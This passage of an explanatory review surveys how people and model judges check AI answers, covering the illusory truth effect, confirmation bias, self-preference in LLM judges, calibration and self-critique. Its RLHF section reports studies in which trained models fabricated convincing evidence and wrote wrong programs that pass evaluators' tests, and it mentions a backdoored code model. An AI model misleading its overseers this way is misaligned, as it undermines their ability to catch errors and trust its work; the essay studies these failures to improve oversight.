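Instructions can help, though not reliably. When Cai and colleagues told ten judges to be conservative about accepting answers, the judges rejected 25% more of the wrong answers than they had with explanations alone. Telling them to work out their own answer first raised rejections by 13%. The instruction to be conservative raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate by 23 percentage points but lowered InternVL3.5 8B's by one, so a developer would have to test it on the judge they intend to use.

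Asking judges a more specific question can make a greater difference. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges read explanations that models had given for denying a request. An explanation counted as useful if an exact check showed that changing the facts it named would get the request approved. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Those ratings hardly separated useful explanations from useless ones. Their AUROC, the chance that a random useful explanation scores higher than a random useless one, was between 0.56 and 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

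One of the judges reached 0.97 when asked whether changing exactly those facts would get the request approved. Its task was then to work out a consequence instead of giving an opinion on a plausible paragraph. The researchers could tell that this judge was good enough only because they could compare its answers with the exact check.

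## How people judge fluent wrong answers

Developers usually test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, and they also train models on people's ratings. Both practices assume that people can recognise a wrong answer even when it reads well. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1970s, using single statements instead of long answers. They found that people are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or easy to process.

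### Ease and repetition

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. It depends on the reader as well as the text, since the same sentence is easier to take in the second time.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in colours that stood out clearly, and others were in paler colours that were harder to read. The students judged the paler statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones true more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Later experiments with visual contrast have had mixed results, according to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*.

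Repetition has a larger and more reliable effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes the founding experiment, in which Hasher and colleagues (1977) asked people to rate the validity of statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", which is false. Two and four weeks later, the same people rated more statements, some new and some they had seen before. They rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether they were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising with the number of repetitions.

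*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with large effects were over-represented, a common sign that researchers leave weak results unpublished. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated that repeating a statement raised its perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was 0.17 for news headlines, perhaps because people read those more warily than trivia.

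*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent, valid argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. Ease of processing can therefore reflect real merit, but people notice the feeling of ease more than its source. An argument can feel right because it is sound, because it is well laid out, or because the reader has seen its conclusion before.

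### Whether knowing the answer protects people

Repetition can make a statement seem truer even to people who know the facts, such as someone who reads that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth but knows that the Pacific is larger. Fazio and colleagues showed this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) by including statements about things their participants knew. Most psychologists had assumed that repetition matters only when people don't know the answer.

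Fazio and colleagues also compared two accounts of how people decide. Write F for the probability that ease settles the matter, K for the probability of retrieving the relevant knowledge, and G for the probability of guessing "true" when neither helps. The chance of calling a false statement true is then

ease first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Suppose a person has a 90% chance of knowing that a claim is false, and a 50% chance of guessing that it is true when they have nothing else to go on. Repetition raises the chance that they accept it because it feels easy to process from 20% to 30%. If people rely on ease before they consult their knowledge, the overall chance of accepting the falsehood rises from 24% to 34%. If they consult their knowledge first, it rises only from 6% to 6.5%. The ease-first account fitted the 2015 data better.

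*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes that conclusion. Its knowledge-first model allows that people may find it easier to confirm a true statement from memory than to refute a false one. With that change, the two accounts explained seven earlier data sets about equally well. In a new experiment, 198 people rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged those statements and 60 new ones true or false. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. Only the knowledge-first model fitted this pattern.

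In a second experiment, a hint containing the relevant fact made people much more accurate but did not change the size of the repetition effect. The knowledge-first model again fitted the data better, though not well. Knowledge seems to weaken but not eliminate the effect for claims that people can see are absurd. This is only slightly reassuring for oversight, because people most need help with answers they could not have supplied themselves.

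Asking people to check accuracy helps more. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the effect was 0.42 when people first saw the statements during an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting they were. It was only 0.10, and not clearly different from zero, when people first judged whether the statements were true. This protection seems to fade after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Signs that a particular statement was false, such as a correction or an unreliable source, reversed the effect, and people rated those statements as less true than new ones. These comparisons are mostly between different studies, so other differences in design may explain part of the variation.

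### How training on approval produces convincing errors

Unlike a short trivia statement, a model's answer usually gives reasons that a reader can examine. But developers may have trained the model to give reasons that people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments. They then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

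Human raters are often in a hurry and rely on shortcuts. Earlier research, including work by Hosking and colleagues, found that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The reward model learns these preferences along with the raters' sound judgments. Training then amplifies whatever raises the score. If convincing answers are easier to produce than correct ones, the generator will tend to become more convincing. The people who rate the new answers have the same weaknesses that the reward model copied from earlier raters, so they give higher scores, and the model appears to the developer to have improved.

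Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, or 60% overall. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that raters approve 60% of them, overall approval rises to 70% with no gain in accuracy.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training, without any instruction or reward designed to make a model deceptive. They used two open models with seven billion parameters each, which was small even at the time. One chose between two answers to questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

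For the reading task, 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. Each group judged answers that the models gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which were which. The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model built from ratings of similar arguments and the other with a reward model built from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

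| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before → after | False acceptance rate, before → after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. Before training, the judges already passed 30% to 47% of wrong answers. In one case, their error rate after training was 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

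In programming, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount. Approving one more wrong program raises both figures, while approving one more correct program raises approval and lowers the error rate, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. The students had become worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones, which is the more serious of the two faults that Cai and colleagues distinguished in model judges.

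The judges put at least as much effort into checking the later answers. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the task and reward, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being right instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than RLHF itself.

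Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when it was wrong. In one case it began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, and judges noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its errors had become less like Ben's and more like Anna's, which a reader can't find by looking for contradictions. It also fabricated more convincing evidence. Asked about the effects of moving funds to open-access journals, it wrongly answered that publishers would gain money, citing invented quotations full of figures about national economies. One judge agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

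The programming model learned to write wrong programs that passed every test the judges devised. One such program passed only 27% of the benchmark's own tests. The program the model wrote before training passed 58% of them but failed the first test a judge tried. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so judges relied more on testing and less on following the logic.

The programming result tests human feedback less directly than the reading results do. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This was a reasonable substitute, because it agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the human judges agreed with one another, but it meant that the researchers had chosen the weakness for the model to exploit.

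Such errors are also difficult to detect from a model's internal states. A small classifier that reads these states, called a probe, had achieved an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger. Wen and colleagues found that a similar probe did little better than guessing on their trained programming model.

### The Polish appeal-board exam

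The readers had only three minutes to check an argument about a long passage, and they were not specialists in its subject. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, November 2025) had experts mark model-written text. The study gave three models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, and let them search a database of laws and past rulings. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment in an invented case, and the official examining committee marked it by the usual standards.

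The researchers report that the judgments at first seemed formally correct and legally valid, even to the examiners. This is a remark in the paper, not a measurement, and it concerns only three texts. The marks show how far that impression was from the examiners' final opinion:

| Model that wrote the judgment | Examiners' mark out of 100 | GPT-4o's mark out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
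| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, but all three judgments contained fundamental errors that would have disqualified them whatever their marks. GPT-4.1's judgment was the most polished, and one examiner said that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

Close reading exposed two kinds of fault. A patient reader could find contradictions and gaps in the argument from the text alone, but finding the others required comparing the judgments with the law or the case. The judgments cited articles that do not exist and applied real ones to points they do not govern, and GPT-4.1 addressed a legal problem that was not in the case. The examiners gave all three models zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. GPT-4o gave each of them 28, although Karp and colleagues had given it the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis.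 The examiners and GPT-4o differed much less on style, especially for the two stronger models.

The examiners recovered from a misleading first impression, which is evidence that expert review can work. But they knew the law in question thoroughly, and the researchers worry that less experienced lawyers might stop at the first impression.

### Confirmation bias in people who oversee AI

People without expertise might compensate by questioning the model or looking things up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested both remedies in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The researchers suspected it would affect anyone who sees an AI system's answer before checking it, particularly if the system is usually right.

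In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an answer and a probability, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. They would have done slightly better by always accepting the model's original answers, because it had got three of the four questions (75%) right when the researchers asked it directly.

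People showed some ability to tell when the model was wrong. On average, the conversation multiplied their odds on the model's original answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options, a simple method related to debate. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not clearly more accurate overall.

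In the second study, people had more time and outside sources. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, revised the probability, spent about 20 minutes researching online and revised it again. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right; its actual accuracy was 75%. Half of them also received research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

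The freelancers were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. When GPT-4 was wrong, they became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident still after the research. This happened even in a later group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the explanation. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so someone who checks them one by one will find plenty of support.

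Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the questions that GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones on which web searches tend to mislead people. A separate group of ten, who researched the questions without seeing any AI answers, were also right 73% of the time on average, so GPT-4's answers brought no obvious gain or loss in accuracy. Individual scores in this group varied much more, however, from 50% to 90%, and the two best outscored all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers kept the others from scoring higher. Still, the scores of the 106 clustered close to GPT-4's own accuracy, as one would expect if most of them deferred to it.

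In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The gains may have come largely from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question its overseer can.

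The successes in the first study also depended on the model's inconsistency. People reached the right answer 72 times after the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people drew contradictions out of it, pieced together the answer from its replies to different questions, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model whose false beliefs are consistent with one another, or one that deceives competently.

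## How models rate and critique their own answers

The people in these experiments could often look things up, but a model rating its own answer can usually check it only against what it learned in training, which is also where the answer came from. Developers still use self-ratings because they are inexpensive and need no reference answer. They use the ratings to decide which answers to show a user, which to send to a person for checking, and which the model should rewrite.

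### Three measures of confidence

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The probability a model assigns to an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. This product measures how likely the exact wording is, so it depends on phrasing as well as content. A model could be certain that a bridge opened in 1883 and still split its probability between "1883", "in 1883" and "It opened in 1883". Longer answers also tend to score lower, because each extra token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1.

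Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic dealt with the phrasing problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They showed a model a question and a proposed answer, often one of its own, and asked whether the answer was true or false. They measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to "True", which they called P(True). Large models were fairly well calibrated on this measure once they had seen a few examples of the format. The models tested were mainly pretrained ones, which had learned only to predict text. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, cite later work showing that calibration gets worse after RLHF.

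The remaining method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works even when the developer can't see the model's probabilities. But the model generates the percentage the same way it generates other text, so the number reflects how people write about confidence and which expressions of confidence raters liked. Prasad and Nguyen review one comparison in which stated confidence did better than token probabilities on factual questions, and another in which models stayed overconfident under a range of prompts.

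A familiar falsehood can score well on all three measures. Suppose that hundreds of web pages repeat the guidebook's misprint that the bridge opened in 1873, while only two give the right year. The model has learned that "1873" is the most likely continuation, so the words of the answer have a high probability. When the model sees the answer again, the same pages make "True" likely. When it has to state a percentage, it is unlikely to give a low one. All three scores come from the same source, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the answer is correct.

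Good calibration would not expose the mistake. A well-calibrated model that is 90% sure of each of a hundred answers should get about ten wrong, and 1873 could be one of them.

### Calibrated but incoherent

Confidence scores are coherent in the minimal sense only if they obey the rules of probability. A claim can't be more probable than something that follows from it, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities can't add up to more than 100%.

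A model can be calibrated and still break the rules of probability. Suppose a model gets 70% of a test's yes/no questions right and attaches 70% confidence to every answer, which makes it perfectly calibrated on that test. Ten of the questions ask whether a bridge opened in a particular year of the 1880s. The model answers yes for 1883 and no for the other nine years, each with 70% confidence. It has therefore given 1883 a probability of 70% and each of the other years 30%, for a total of 340%. A model can also follow the rules and be wrong. If it gives a probability of 95% to 1873, which is the wrong year, and the same probability to every anniversary it calculates from that year, it breaks no rule, but its confidence is badly misplaced.

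*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, introduces CoherenceBench, a benchmark for detecting such violations. The paper found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, even when their scores looked well calibrated. Common methods of improving calibration did not remove the violations. Some of these methods rescale all the scores along one rising curve, which preserves their order, so a model that was more confident in "1883" than in "the 1880s" still is. RLHF and step-by-step reasoning made the scores more useful but did not make them coherent.

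Incoherence of this kind matters when a model has to act on its confidence or revise it. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested how well seven models do both, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements, such as age and blood glucose, and took the probability of its one-letter answer as its estimate that the patient had diabetes. Then they revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be for a patient with diabetes and for one without, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the second estimate should have been.

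The models' second estimates differed from those calculated with Bayes' theorem by up to 30% on average. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the real diagnosis worse than both the calculated estimate and the model's first estimate, which it had made with less information. This is evidence in favour of coherence, since combining a model's own judgments coherently gave better answers than the model gave directly. However, the models had to reply with one letter and no reasoning, so the test may understate what they can do when they work through the evidence.

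The researchers then asked for probabilities on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, showed the models the market's price and had them bet. Suppose that a contract costs q and pays 1 if an event happens, and that a bettor gives the event a higher probability, p. To maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, the bettor should stake this share of it:

(p − q) / (1 − q)

At a price of 0.5, a model that believes the event is 70% likely should stake 40% of its money. Most models' bets were further from the best stake than never betting would have been. Models often bet on the wrong side, so their errors were more than poor arithmetic. No model's bets matched the direction of its beliefs more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their beliefs in most cases. A model might reasonably move its estimate towards the price after seeing it, but that would not explain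 a bet on the other side. Most models could bet correctly on a fair coin. A model's calibration did not reliably predict whether its bets would fit its beliefs.

Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong, to see whether they gave up uncertain answers more readily than confident ones. On a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means that models always defend their more confident answers more often, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when the researchers measured confidence by token probability, so it was more likely to abandon the answers it was more confident in. An overseer therefore can't tell from one of these numbers what the model will do.

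### Both sides expect to win

Debates offer another test of coherence. Only one side can win, so the two debaters' chances of winning must add up to 100%. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates between pairs drawn from ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each debate had three rounds, and after each speech the model privately estimated its chance of winning.

| Debate | Average confidence after opening | After closing | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
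|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A model against its copy | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A model against its copy, with the chance of winning given as 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

People are also often overconfident at the start of a debate. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. The models' increase in confidence during the debate is harder to justify. Each model gave its final estimate after reading its own closing speech but not its opponent's, so it had new arguments for only one side. A well-calibrated debater would allow for that. The models appear to have become more confident from writing and rereading a case they were assigned to defend.

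These figures are about winning debates, not about truth, and many of the debates were about policies on which people reasonably disagree. Still, they give a reason to distrust the confidence a model states after arguing for an answer. Telling the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% removed most of the overconfidence, but a developer who asks whether an answer is true can't tell the model the right probability in advance.

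### Whether models favour their own work

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than other judges' ratings or the ground truth would justify. A model that gives its own answers high marks may be writing good answers, so researchers need an independent measure of quality to detect self-preference.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured models' preference for their own answers against the combined verdict of three other models, which agreed with human judges on 74 of 100 pairs of answers. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, but the outside models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so its preference wasn't evidence of bias. Smaller judges did favour their own answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own 41.7 percentage points more often than the outside verdict supported, compared with 2.1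 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

A weak judge can also choose its own bad answer because it can't tell which answer is better. To remove this effect, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked only at cases in which the judge's own answer was the worse of two. They replaced that answer with one from another model that was also worse than the same rival, and asked the judge again. If the judge was just as likely to choose the replacement, its original choice had nothing to do with authorship. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests:

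| Judge | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from choosing another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judges chose almost at random. Larger judges chose their own worse answers less often, but when they did, having written the answer explained more of the choice. *Beyond the Surface* found that self-preference shrinks with model size, but that decline may mostly reflect less uncertainty. Across all their experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, although their abstract describes the same figure differently. Half of the earlier results they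 reproduced lost statistical significance.

Models can favor their own answers even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests, which the researchers could check by running the programs. For each model, they divided the rate at which it wrongly accepted its own failures by the average rate at which it wrongly accepted those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.03 for Gemma 3 27B, 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

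GPT-5's ratio looks worse than it is, because 97% of its verdicts were right and both rates are probably low. A strong model's failures may also be subtler than a weak model's, and so harder for any judge to spot. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5's verdicts on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, using only criteria that both GPT-5 and a rival had failed. The ratio was still 1.30 against GPT-oss-120B and 1.46 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. A majority vote of five judges from different families cut GPT-5's ratio on the programs from 20 to about 4. More reasoning by the judge did not reduce self-preference on a separate instruction-following test.

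### Predictability, recognition and shared beliefs

Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models acting as judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Predictability is usually measured by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a model gives each token in a text a probability of 0.5, the text has a perplexity of 2, and less predictable text has a higher perplexity. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model because it chose tokens it found likely. Its preference for its own answers would then resemble the illusory truth effect, in which people are more likely to believe a claim that is familiar.

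The main rival account is that models recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng) found that judges that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. A forum post about the paper, with the same title, adds that the three judges could most easily tell their summaries from human-written ones, and also favoured their own most strongly over those. But recognition may be a side effect. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may consider a certain style good and therefore write in it. That would fit a result in *Beyond the Surface*, where the self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points when another model rewrote both answers in the same style.

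Pombal and colleagues tested both accounts on nine open models. If predictability were the whole explanation, the bias should disappear when a judge's own programs are compared with equally predictable ones by other models. Among the most predictable quarter of programs, the ratio was still 1.48. The bias was more closely related to recognition, with a ratio of 1.88 for programs that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the bias, because a judge may be more inclined to claim a program that it thinks is right.

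Changing the label on an answer gives more direct evidence about what causes self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each pick sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated one another's sets from 1 to 7. Without labels, GPT-5.5 rated its own sets 0.86 points higher than other models' sets, but most judges also gave high ratings to the sets that strong models had chosen. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers controlled for this and for how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same rating.

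They then labelled the sets, sometimes falsely, as the judge's own selection or another language model's. Sets labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's averaged about 4.5. All ten judges gave higher marks under the "own" label, and who had actually chosen the set made almost no difference. Telling a judge that work is its own can therefore be enough to change its verdict, even when there is no familiar style to respond to.

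Models can favour their own answers even when no label identifies them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, September 2026), eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other seven models did, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing the names reduced this bias by 0.09 places. Real names carry reputations, which may be why they had a different effect from the anonymous labels in the story experiment.

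Besides style and recognition, a model may favor its own answers because it tends to give the same answer twice. A comment on the forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* notes that judging an answer partly means answering the question again and comparing the results. The judge is therefore more likely to mark its own answer as correct. If a model wrongly treats a drug as safe, it will recommend the drug and then give that recommendation a high mark.

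Most of these experiments can't rule out that a judge favors its own answers because they match its beliefs. Ansari and colleagues hold the quality of an answer constant by comparing how different judges rank it, but a judge's medical beliefs may still match its own answer best. Roytburg and colleagues replace one poor answer with another, but the judge may be able to see why the new one is poor. A judge that misread a programming problem when it wrote the code may misread it again when it predicts the test results. For oversight, shared beliefs are the most troubling explanation, because hiding authorship and rewriting the style wouldn't change them.

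### Draft, critique, revision

Self-critique adds two steps to ordinary generation. The model writes a draft, looks for faults in it, and then rewrites it in the light of what it found. The procedure can fix a wrong draft or spoil a right one. Write a for the share of drafts that are right, r for the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs, and s for the share of right drafts that it spoils. The share of right answers after revision is

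a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

Revision improves accuracy only if (1 − a) × r is greater than a × s, where a is the share of drafts that are right, r is the chance that a wrong draft is repaired, and s is the chance that a right draft is spoiled. When 90% of drafts are right, r has to be more than nine times s. The required ratio rises as generators improve, so critics have to spoil right drafts less often relative to how often they repair wrong ones.

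*REIN* (2026) reports results for a model trained to reflect on its drafts and to abstain when unsure. The model corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). Because about 77% of the drafts were right, the correction rate had to be more than 3.3 times the spoiling rate for revision to produce a net gain, and it was about 12 times. But most wrong drafts stayed wrong unless the model declined to answer.

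Reasoning models often reconsider their answers without being told to. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models, including DeepSeek-R1, and used another model to find every point where a solution reached a possible answer. They counted each stretch of text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections kept the same answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

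That figure is a share of all reflections, including the many that follow answers that are already right, so it is lower than the chance that reflection corrects a wrong answer. If three quarters of reflections start from a right answer, then correcting the answer in 2% of all reflections means correcting it in 8% of those that start from a wrong one. The overall benefit was still small, since reflections took up 17% to 48% of the models' tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

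Long reflections in training data seem to help mainly by improving a model's first answer. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions containing either one candidate answer or six, with the same total amount of text in each case. The models trained on six were about 4 points more accurate, but 3.75 of those points came from getting the first answer right more often and only 0.3 from correcting it later.

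Models can fix more of their mistakes when asked more pointed questions. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined what DeepSeek-R1 did after giving an answer. The model's checks fixed only five failed answers, all of which were wrong only in their formatting. The researchers then took 62 wrong answers that DeepSeek-R1 or another reasoning model, QwQ, had failed to correct, and prompted the model to explain the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and change its strategy. This fixed 43 of them. But the researchers used these prompts only on answers they knew were wrong, and asking about the cause of a failure reveals that there was one, which a model doesn't know in ordinary self-critique.

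### Errors that a model corrects only in others

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it doesn't know better or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by putting the same mistake in different places. In one condition, the user's message contains the mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the researcher inserts it into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. Everything else is the same. The blind spot is then

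1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

The blind spot score is 0 if a model corrects the same errors equally well in users' messages and in its own replies, and 1 if it never corrects them in its own replies. A model that corrects 80% of errors in users' messages and 28% of the same errors in its own replies has a score of 0.65.

Tsui tested 14 open models that had not been trained for extended reasoning, using errors that ranged from trivial slips to faults in multi-step mathematics. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

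Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct it. Tsui traces the problem to training data. Words such as "Wait" and "However" rarely appear in the example answers that developers use to train ordinary assistants, which show polished solutions with few corrections. They are common in data from reasoning models. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

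These results are encouraging mainly for careless mistakes. Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. The errors were also inserted rather than made by the models, and the blind spot counts only those that the model can correct when they come from someone else. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may have had the knowledge to find some of the remaining errors. Many are probably like Anna's opening year, which looks right to the model wherever it appears.

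### Training a model to check itself

Better self-checking may have to come from training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, compared two ways of training three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. One rewarded a model for solving problems. The other rewarded it only for saying correctly whether its own solutions were right. The researchers then measured how accurately each model judged another model's solutions:

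| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training three models to solve problems barely improved the smallest one's ability to check solutions and made the middle one worse at it. Training them to verify solutions instead made all three better at checking. It also made them about as good at solving problems as the models trained to solve them, although they weren't rewarded for solving. After learning to verify, the 7B model averaged 38.4% across six benchmarks, compared with 38.9% after learning to solve, and used about a quarter as many tokens.

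The training worked because it used information from outside the model. A program compared each solution with a reference answer and labelled it right or wrong, so the model learned which of its solutions had failed. The method needs problems with known answers, and whether the skill carries over to questions without them is a separate matter. The researchers also discarded any problem the model got wrong on every attempt. This is sensible for training, since such problems are usually too hard to teach the model much, but it also removes the cases in which the model makes the same mistake every time. The model therefore gets no practice at rejecting its most consistent errors.

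### What a critic with the same beliefs can add

A critique can be useful even if it contains no new evidence about the world. Working out an answer and checking it are different computations, and the check may catch a slip in arithmetic, a contradiction, or a failure to use a fact the model knew. A patient reader with the model's knowledge could find such faults, including Ben's wrong centenary. For the same reason, P(True) can be useful to an overseer by revealing doubts that the answer doesn't express.

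A model's critique of its own answer can't supply facts that the model lacks. If the model learned incorrectly that a bridge opened in 1873, it will check its answer against that same date and find a match. Asking it to be stricter may make it reject more answers of every kind, but gives it no reason to reject the wrong date in particular.

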